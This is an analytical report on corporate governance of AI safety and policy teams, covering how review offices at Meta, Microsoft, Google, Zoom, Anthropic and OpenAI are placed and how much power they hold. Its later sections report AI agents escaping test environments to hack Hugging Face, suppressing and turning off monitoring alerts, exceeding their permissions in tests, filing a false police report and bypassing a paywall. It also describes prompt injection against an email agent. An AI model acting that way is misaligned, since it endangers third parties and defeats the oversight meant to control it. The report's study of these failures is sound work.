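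It is unclear who will get content policy. If Mahoney gets it and Powell McCormick takes all of government relations, Meta will have roughly the separation that its employees asked for in 2020. If "policy duties" covers both the content rules and part of the lobbying, Mahoney's job will look much like Gadde's at Twitter.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers could face the same conflict whenever a product rule affects officials personally. For example, a company might have to decide whether to let people use its image generator to mock a governor whose state is drafting an AI law.

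OpenAI has both a product policy team and a global affairs operation. Under its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, the company encourages large states to adopt similar AI rules, which could then work as a national standard. Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI* reported three new appointments to this operation in September 2026 and said that OpenAI had already helped shape transparency laws in California and New York.

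It is unclear which executive the product policy team reports to, so outsiders can't tell where its reporting line meets that of the lobbyists. The dispute over adult mode doesn't settle this, because Ryan Beiermeister opposed a product decision and no public account describes lobbyists taking a side.

At Anthropic, by contrast, technical testers have worked near the policy staff. Its Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities, for example in cybersecurity. Columbia IGP's *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025) described the team as unique among AI companies for its mandate both to evaluate models and to publicise the findings widely. Jack Clark, a co-founder, was then head of policy. Jen Weedon, a Columbia University researcher who studies such teams, pointed out that a red team's place in the organisation chart shapes its incentives.

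In March 2026 Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team into the new Anthropic Institute, along with its teams for societal impacts and economic research. Clark leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit. eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* reports that Anthropic separately expanded its Public Policy team and gave Sarah Heck a new role as part of that change. The testers now belong to a research institute rather than the department that lobbies, but their leader is the former head of policy. On its *Frontier Red Team* page, as of November 2026, Anthropic still lists "Bridging research and policy" as part of the work and promises evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry.

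This placement lets governments learn about a new danger from the people who measured it, and it keeps control of the testers away from a head of product whose goals include the launch. The risk is different from the one at Facebook, where lobbyists could weaken a rule to please a politician. At Anthropic, someone who wants governments to take AI risks seriously might prefer to publish the most alarming results, while someone who wants the company to look responsible might prefer the ones that make its safeguards look good. The published selection could then be misleading even if the tests were sound.

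There is no public evidence that this has happened. An outside evaluator could check by comparing what the team published with everything it found, including results that embarrassed the company or weakened its case for regulation.

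## What happens when a central, legal or compliance office reviews products from outside?

A central, legal or compliance office sits outside the product organisation. Its staff don't share the product team's launch targets, and it can apply the same rules across the company. But they can't attend every design meeting, so they depend on products being referred to them. The company decides which products the office must review, the product teams describe what they are building, and the reviewers tell the teams what to change before launch.

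People who work with such offices often complain that reviewers hear about products too late and end up asking only whether a product is legal.

### Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI

When Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in 2023, it kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's general rules and reviews its riskiest products. Most public information about the office's recent work comes from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), so the figures and accounts of individual reviews are self-reported.

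Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, leads the office. A Responsible AI Council meets quarterly to oversee the programme. Brad Smith, the vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead the council, and its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. The company's responsible AI leaders also meet regularly with a board committee on environmental, social and public policy.

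A council can oversee a programme without being part of its reporting line, and this description omits who sets Crampton's pay and the office's budget. Both leaders of the council also have other interests in its decisions. Smith is responsible for Microsoft's legal work and government relations. Scott was one of the two executives whose pressure to ship OpenAI's models quickly came up when Microsoft cut the Ethics and Society team in 2022.

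Product teams must notify the office of any "sensitive use", according to Microsoft's filing in OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A product falls into this category if its foreseeable use or misuse could do one of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as a system that decides who gets healthcare first could
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory could
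- restrict human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds could restrict the right to assemble

The hypothetical tool that ranks job applicants would meet the first criterion, so its product manager would have to contact the office. That is much better than the office having to find out about products through friends on other teams, as long as product managers recognise sensitive uses.

Other generative AI products go through a quicker procedure. An employee answers a few factual questions, and the system automatically assigns the product a risk level and a list of requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch products that get the wrong list.

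Between July 2025 and June 2026, the office handled more than 450 sensitive uses, about nine a week, and Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, about 48 a week. The sensitive uses team has processed just over 1,900 cases since 2019, almost a quarter of them in the latest year. More than 30% of the latest year's cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and nearly 30% involved systems built for a particular customer.

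These numbers show that the office is busy, but judging its influence would require knowing how many products it stopped or substantially changed.

It is also hard to tell who makes the final decision. Microsoft says the office gives "guidance" to the teams that build products, and the company's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) called the work "hands-on counseling". These descriptions suggest that the office has a right to be consulted. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, the company has also claimed that it declined to build and deploy certain applications after such reviews. Someone at Microsoft can evidently reject an application, though it may be a more senior executive acting on the office's advice.

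Microsoft has described its review of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars in a company's Microsoft 365 system. Cowork needed a sensitive use review because it acts for the user. The reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks products to find weaknesses, identified the main risks, including that a hidden instruction in a web page or document might take control of the agent.

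The team developing Cowork then tested it against those risks and added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original request gave permission. It also refuses to evaluate an employee's performance. Microsoft offered it to a limited group of customers in late March 2026 and released it generally in June.

Copilot Health answers medical questions using a person's health records. The office and the product team worried that its answers might rely on poor sources or miss something the user hadn't mentioned. The team had the product draw on credible sources and ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians helped test it, and the first release in May 2026 went only to selected American adults.

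In both cases the reviewers helped choose which risks to test for, but the product team ran much of the testing. This saves the office a lot of work, and the product team knows the system best, but it also means that the people who want to launch produce much of the evidence for launching. Microsoft chose these examples for publication and both products shipped, so the examples can't show what happens when a product team refuses to make a change.

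### Google's reviewers keep moving

Google founded its Responsible Innovation team in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with Google's algorithms. Jen Gennai, who had helped write the company's new AI Principles, led the team. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, the team included specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, who worked with product teams to check that products followed the principles.

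Teams across Google could submit projects for review. The reviewers usually gave feedback but sometimes blocked an idea, and they stopped the release of AI image generators, according to WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Google's competitors were eager to sell image generators, so this case is the best evidence among these companies that an outside office can stop a valuable product.

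Google's team had about 30 people and did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which reproduces the start of the WIRED article. That is about 17 reviews per person even if each review had only one reviewer, so many must have been fairly brief.

In early 2024 Gennai left the role and Google split up her team. The team had been part of the Office of Compliance and Integrity, inside the global affairs division, and about 90% of its staff moved to trust and safety in the same division (Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*). A Google spokesperson told WIRED that the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, and some employees doubted the claim.

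That April, Pichai announced more changes in a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*. The responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had already moved into central trust and safety, which was getting more money for testing. Google was also standardising launch requirements for AI features.

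The result was a hybrid in which some reviewers worked beside the researchers who trained the models, while a central team tested the products that used them. DeepMind also had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed its research, projects and collaborations. As of March 2026, its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

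Then Google reversed part of this. In August 2026 it emerged that DeepMind's AI responsibility team, roughly 90 people, would move to global affairs in early September. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some staff feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. The team assesses whether Gemini models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it needs access to unreleased models and their developers. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes a similar worry that the team would lose this access.

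According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, King assured staff about the team's remit, access, computing power and headcount. These assurances are specific enough for staff to check within a few model releases, by seeing whether the team receives new versions of Gemini later than it used to or has to wait for computing time.

Global affairs therefore now appears to handle much of Google's launch review, since it includes the former DeepMind team and, unless Google has moved it since 2024, trust and safety. It is unclear whether the council at DeepMind still works as it did in March, or who makes the final decision to release a model. The reviewers are now further from the people who want to launch Gemini, but closer to the people who lobby for Google. Facebook's experience suggests that this change could do more harm than good if the same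 executive has to keep governments happy and decide what the testers may report.

### Zoom's compliance team

Zoom is a useful comparison because its trust and safety team sits in a compliance department but has had a lot of influence on the product. The main source is *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, which Maxim, Parecki and Cornett published in 2022 while working at Zoom.

Before the pandemic, Zoom sold mostly to businesses, and one customer support specialist dealt with most reports of abuse. In spring 2020 schools and churches began using it, and strangers broke into their meetings to shout abuse or show obscene images. Zoom stopped work on new features for 90 days to concentrate on privacy, safety and security. In May it made trust and safety a standalone team and hired an experienced lawyer to run it.

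Two years later the team had 27 people, with about 35 specialists elsewhere in the company. The team was part of compliance, whose head reported to the chief operating officer. The engineers who built its tools reported to the engineering organisation, although most of them worked only on trust and safety.

TSPA warns that a team under the legal chief may not influence new products. The same could easily be true of a team in a compliance department, but it doesn't seem to be true at Zoom. The company added a button that lets a host pause a meeting, remove an intruder and report them. It also built a tool that searches for public posts containing meeting links and warns the hosts.

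The team also wrote rules for OnZoom, a public directory of events, before Zoom launched it. Zoom had no detailed rules for what people could host there. The team made mock pages, in the product's real design, for events that fell into grey areas and showed them to the executives. Each executive voted on every event before anyone discussed it, so that they wouldn't influence each other. The team then repeated the exercise with the cases that had caused the most disagreement.

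This was partly a way to win authority. Maxim and colleagues wanted the executives to let the team decide hard cases and to defend its decisions afterwards. Zoom now has four levels of review for reports of abuse. Cases that the first two levels of analysts can't settle go to the team's leaders, who decide by consensus, and then to a panel of eight employees from around the company. But these decisions concern what users do on Zoom. The right to remove an event doesn't let the team stop a launch, and the paper doesn't describe it doing so.

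The crisis probably gave the team much of its influence, because customers were angry, executives had frozen other work, and almost any safety feature would have had support. Zoom's staff are also describing their own success. Even so, their experience shows that a compliance department can include a team that designs products, especially if it has engineers who work on little else.

Maxim and colleagues don't treat the department a trust and safety team sits in as very important. They suspect that most teams sit wherever the first people to do the work happened to be. They suggest that anyone who can influence the choice might look for an effective boss who understands the work, gives the team autonomy or is close to important decisions.

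### Meta's automated reviews

Meta has moved away from central review by people. In November 2023, The Information reported that the company had broken up its Responsible AI team, moving most of its members to the generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support this work across the company. It had made much the same argument when it closed its Responsible Innovation team the year before.

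Meta had human reviewers assess new features for privacy risks and other harms. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, immediately receive a decision listing the risks and the launch requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. Human reviewers would still look at some projects, but no longer by default.

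Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess new and complicated issues. According to NPR's documents, the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Companies have a good reason to automate some reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers have 1,000 hours for 1,000 launches. If they review everything, they can spend one hour on each launch. If software handles 900 of the launches, they can spend ten hours on each of the other 100, which is enough to test a product properly. But if the questionnaire wrongly rates 2% of the 900 as low-risk, 18 risky products reach users without anyone outside the product team reviewing them.

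So how well products are sorted matters more than the percentage of reviews Meta automates. Product managers supply the answers, and they have a reason to describe a product as routine. They may also miss a risk, which is why the company needed reviewers. Microsoft's questionnaire has the same weakness. Either company could measure the problem by having people review a random sample of the products that software had cleared, and could publish how often the reviewers disagreed with the software.

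### The chatbot guidelines

Human approval can also fail. In August 2025, Reuters exposed passages in Meta's chatbot guidelines about romantic conversations with children. The document, more than 200 pages long, told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they trained the chatbots. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

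Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on children, Meta removed them and called them an error. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

Either several departments missed a mistake in a document whose whole purpose was to draw such lines, or they agreed to the text. In both cases, there is little reason to rely on separate approvals as a safeguard.

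Adding a reviewer reduces mistakes only if that person can catch ones the others miss. Three reviewers who each miss a bad rule 20% of the time would all miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their mistakes were unrelated. If all three rely on the same assumption, for example that someone else has checked the section on children, they could all miss it almost 20% of the time.

The departments may also have been checking for different things. A lawyer can check whether a rule breaks the law, a lobbyist whether it will cause political trouble, and an engineer whether contractors can apply it. All of them can approve a rule without anyone being responsible for asking whether the company should behave that way. This is only one possible explanation, because there is no public record of what each department at Meta checked.

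Pressure from the chief executive may also have influenced the reviewers. Messages in the New Mexico case suggest that employees knew Mark Zuckerberg wanted looser limits. A reviewer in the legal department is independent of the head of product but not of the chief executive. If the reviewers thought Zuckerberg had already settled the general approach, they may have concentrated on smaller points.

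### Do outside reviewers hear late and think like lawyers?

The complaint that outside offices review products too late is convincing, but their distance from the product team is only part of the cause. Maxim and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented company that announces customer reviews a week before launch, when nobody has written rules for them and staff cannot remove abusive ones.

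Microsoft requires teams to refer certain products for review, which should help. In 2025 it also started an Emerging Technologies programme to advise teams on new abilities, such as an assistant's memory of past conversations, before formal rules exist. Whether this works depends on when teams contact the office. A product manager can meet a duty to notify the office by doing so just two weeks before launch. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing how long before release each sensitive use reached the office.

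The evidence for a drift towards legal compliance is weaker. Two of Microsoft's criteria for a sensitive use cover psychological injury and human rights, which go well beyond whether a product is lawful. Google's reviewers worked from the company's own principles, and Zoom's team designed features. But Microsoft recently analysed more than 100 existing and proposed laws while rewriting its rules, and it is fitting legal ideas of "high-risk" AI into its sensitive use reviews. An office that does this may gradually lose interest in harms that no law mentions.

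Advisers inside product teams can drift in the same way because, as Ahlawat and colleagues found, arguments about the law and product quality are the ones that work. If that is the main cause of the drift, moving the office out of the legal department won't change much.

Consistency is probably an advantage of a central office, though none of these companies has published a measurement of it. Microsoft applies the same three criteria to a hospital system and an office assistant. Zoom's team leaders record their decisions so they can treat similar cases the same way. But a mistake in a central rule also affects more products. If one product team at Meta had written bad guidance on children for its own product, another team might have written something better.

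Google's blocked image generators support the claim that distance makes it easier to say no, because the reviewers didn't depend on the people who wanted to release the product. But they still depended on Google's senior executives, who later broke up the team. Meta's reviewers also depended on senior executives when the company decided to automate most of their work. Some industries are legally required to have compliance officers, but no law protected these reviewers' roles, so a company that found them inconvenient could reorganise them without overruling any of their reviews.

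## What followed when OpenAI put its safety teams under research?

OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams repeatedly since 2024. In July 2026 it placed them under a research executive, an arrangement that TSPA's guidance does not assess. Over the next five months the company shelved a model after safety tests, dismissed three safety researchers and was sued by California. The new reporting line may have affected some of these events, but its effect is hard to separate from the aftermath of an attack that same July, in which OpenAI's own AI agents hacked another company.

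### The earlier teams

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team that month. In October 2024 it closed the AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that can do most human work. A third team, Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's mission to employees and the public, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026.

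The Preparedness team was closer to launch decisions because it tested new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It changed leaders often, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the head of the team, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became, in his words, "an intern" on a healthcare project.

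An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work. The company had also put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose leaders serve one-year terms. OpenAI then hired a new Head of Preparedness in early 2026, and that person still held the post in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

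### The merger of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarises a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had explained the change. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment (the work of making models do what their developers intend). She became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under her. It is unclear whether Heidecke left because of the merger.

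Chen justified the change by saying that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner. He told Wired that integration would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

This is plausible because much of the work happens during training. Heidecke's job had covered alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous abilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The first two shape a model during training, which is also when OpenAI's sycophantic 2025 update went wrong. A safety team that works with the trainers can ask for a different reward at that stage, rather than asking for a filter or a delay once the model is finished.

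The objection is that the safety staff are less independent under research. If they wanted two weeks to examine a model before the next stage of training, and the researchers wanted to use the same computers to continue, the dispute would go to the manager both groups now share, who is Glaese or, if she does not manage those researchers, Chen. That manager is also responsible for how quickly the research advances. Joel Kaplan had a similar conflict of duties at Facebook.

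Leike's complaint about computing power raises a practical concern. A company can weaken a safety team without rejecting any of its advice, by giving the team too little computing power to produce convincing results.

The new reporting line does separate the safety teams somewhat from ChatGPT's usage targets. On the day of Wired's report, CNBC reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would keep control of the ChatGPT business after Fidji Simo, its previous head, stepped down. Jain's staff can escalate objections to a ChatGPT feature through Glaese and Chen without asking anyone in Brockman's organisation, so they depend more on the people who train the model than on those who sell it.

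The merger may also have changed less than the headlines suggested. Stan points out that OpenAI was putting its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in under two years. If so, comparing the months before and after July 2026 means comparing two similar arrangements.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the claim in The Next Web. The next day, the article added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

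Nobody appears to have lost a job, and neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks, including biological and cyber risks. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, and called her "our head of safety".

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a team. OpenAI had already described the work as spread across several teams in spring 2025, which makes a sudden break-up in July 2026 less likely. But it later hired a Head of Preparedness, whom it did not mention in its reply to The Next Web, and the role's current duties are unclear.

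Constantin's main criticism is that no single team has a full view of a model's risks any more. That could matter when a danger comes from a combination of abilities. A cybersecurity specialist might think a model's hacking skills are manageable, and a colleague might think the same about its ability to run long experiments without help. But a model with both could break out of a test environment and keep working for days. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could combine the specialists' findings, but Jain also runs the rest of the safety organisation. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by naming the person who writes the combined assessment before each launch.

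### Adult mode

The dispute over ChatGPT's adult mode took place before the merger. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its product policy chief, in January 2026 on grounds she disputes. It is still unclear which executive she reported to, so outsiders can't say who rejected her advice or whether she could take it higher. They also can't use the case to judge a safety team under research, because she worked on product rules.

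By late March OpenAI had put adult mode on hold. Beiermeister and the company's wellbeing council got the result they wanted, at least for a while, but it is hard to tell whether their advice led to it. Their objections may have made executives less willing to spend time on the feature, or executives may have paused it for purely commercial reasons. If Beiermeister had still been at the company in March, people might now cite adult mode as a policy office's success.

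Even if her dismissal was unrelated to her objection, colleagues saw a prominent opponent of a launch leave while the company was still preparing it. Some may have become more cautious about objecting, and a denial from the company would do little to reassure them.

### A launch that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had sometimes done more than it had permission to do.

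Less than three months after the merger, OpenAI held back a new version of its flagship model because of how the model behaved in the company's own tests. This is good evidence that a safety team under research can stop a launch. The decision also fits the launch rule that OpenAI adopted after the sycophantic update, which made unreliable behaviour a reason to block a release.

The safety team's role in this is less clear. The report does not establish who ran the tests, who recommended holding the model or whether anyone argued for releasing it. Research leaders may have wanted to hold it as much as the safety staff did. If so, the decision did not test the reporting line, which matters most when the two groups disagree.

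Outside pressure may also have changed the decision. By September OpenAI was still dealing with the July attack, and a coalition of state attorneys general had demanded more openness about it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In the invented launch used earlier, which was worth 10 and had an expected harm of 15, a decision-maker who counts half of the harm weighs 7.5 against 10 and launches. If investigations and lawsuits force the company to bear 70% of the harm, the same person weighs 10.5 against 10 and holds the launch, even if the reporting line and their concern for the public stay the same.

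A better test would be a model that fails a safety test during a quiet period, when a competitor has just released something better.

### Three dismissals

David Robinson, a senior member of the Safety Systems team, resigned in late September and criticised OpenAI's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three other members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

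Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had investigated the July attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post about his dismissal. In it, he says that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He says nobody gave him details or put anything in writing.

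Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. AI agents often write out their reasoning as they work, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. He had been telling colleagues for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to do this.

Balesni said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and that the three researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reported that the three also denied being the source of an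 article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a fuller account in a note on 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising them. They also praised the three researchers for their willingness to challenge ideas and agreed with them that the whole industry needs to commit to ensuring that models can still be monitored.

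The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job is to give an investigator information can easily share more than a policy allows, especially if the boundary is vague. A company can also enforce such a policy more strictly against people it finds troublesome. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this, but the company has not explained what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't check its account either. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules.

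The reporting line matters here because the people who heard the researchers' warnings were close to the people who judged their conduct. The head of safety told Korbak he had lost the company's trust, and the research leaders then defended the decision in public. It is unclear who carried out the investigation. After losing their jobs, the researchers addressed their own letter to OpenAI's board members and three oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee.

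A safety team that reports to the chief executive or the legal department could lose people in the same way. But its researchers might at least be able to criticise a training method without depending on the head of research for their jobs.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack and the company's safety promises. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that OpenAI broke unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but may not know first-hand.

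International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. The table separates the state's accusations from facts OpenAI has reported.

| Claim in the complaint | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 | OpenAI announced the attack itself |
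| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's own count, according to the state; these were not all cyberattacks |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack | Allegation; OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak | Allegation |
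| A culture that put growth and rapid development before safety made the attack predictable | Allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Allegation; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and stronger safeguards. The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

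The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the case goes to trial, internal messages could reveal who warned whom before July, as they did in New Mexico's case against Meta.

For now, the complaint offers some support for Korbak's concern about monitoring. The state notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. About a month later, the company published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both publications suggest his warning was about a real problem, but they don't show why OpenAI dismissed him.

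The alleged failures also show a limit of launch review. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and the state says that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some protections when it trains and tests such models. Even the power to veto any public release would not have let a safety team stop these experiments. The team would have needed authority over the experiments themselves, including the right to refuse a test until the environment was secure.

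Integrating a safety team with research could help the team get that authority, because its staff would know which experiments were coming. But it could also make the authority harder to use, because stopping an experiment would delay their own manager's work.

### What else could explain these events

The merger can't have caused much of what California describes. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Wired reported the merger only on 10 July. California says OpenAI's agents had already taken non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The company must have built the test environment and most of its monitoring before the merger, when Heidecke still ran safety systems.

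Companies with different reporting lines also had incidents. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over AI systems that had acted without human control. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups allege that AI agents sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. News reports cited in the complaint attribute both incidents to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team belongs to an institute outside the product organisation, so that arrangement evidently didn't prevent such problems.

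CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has testified to Congress that many leading AI developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If those methods are weak, moving the safety team under a different executive won't strengthen them much. These shared methods support Pusateri's point about the industry, but they don't excuse any particular failure at OpenAI. Nobody has published incident rates that would allow a fair comparison between the companies.

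Comparing OpenAI's own incident counts from before and after July would also be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents escape their limits 100 times in each half of the year. If monitoring catches 20% of the escapes in the first half and 80% in the second, the company will report 20 incidents and then 80, although its agents behaved no worse. A merger that improved monitoring could therefore make the safety record look worse. For a fair comparison, the company would need to publish how many tests it ran and how it searched for incidents.

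More useful evidence would come from individual decisions. OpenAI could record when its safety staff first heard about each model, what they asked for and who refused. If Chen is right, they would hear earlier after July 2026 and win more changes during training. The objection about independence could also be right, in which case they would lose more of the disputes in which a change would delay research.

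Outsiders may see a little of this. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on the day California sued, but their access fell short of what Sam Altman had promised. By early December, one of them, Apollo Research, was complaining that OpenAI had restricted its work to part of one model's training, according to a brief report in Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). An OpenAI employee replied that this part covered the whole training run of the company's next frontier model.

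## Can a line to the board, or a legal duty, make the advice binding?

Executives can usually overrule a safety adviser without anyone above them finding out. That is harder when an officer or committee works with the executives day to day but also reports directly to the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. An executive who rejects a warning then has to expect questions from the directors.

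In the hypothetical launch worth 10, with an expected harm of 15, an executive who counted half of the harm gained 2.5 by launching without a fix. If overruling the adviser in view of the board would make this executive lose trust worth 3, launching is worth −0.5, so the executive holds back the launch. But if the directors notice only one such decision in four, the expected loss is 0.75, and the executive launches anyway.

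Directors can easily miss a lot because most work part-time and get their information from the executives they oversee. A legal duty can help by letting a regulator or court punish a company that ignores its own procedures.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of staff and a Safety and Security Committee of board members. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, the advisory group reviews test results for models that might become dangerous in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The group can recommend a launch, ask for more tests, or find that the safeguards are too weak.

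The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group's participation. In the framework's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it can't delay a launch by refusing to finish its review. When the framework came out, Obsolete noted that OpenAI had not named the members.

The group therefore has only a right to be consulted. But OpenAI promises to document its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to some limits on sensitive information. An executive who overrules the group may have to explain the decision to colleagues who have read its advice.

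The board committee has more power. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that it gained the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. Sam Altman was an original member but left in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

The committee has used that authority. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging.

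This is the best public evidence that a board committee can hold up an AI launch. The evidence would be more informative if it included which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether OpenAI's safety staff had asked for the delay. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept.

### What the attorneys general added

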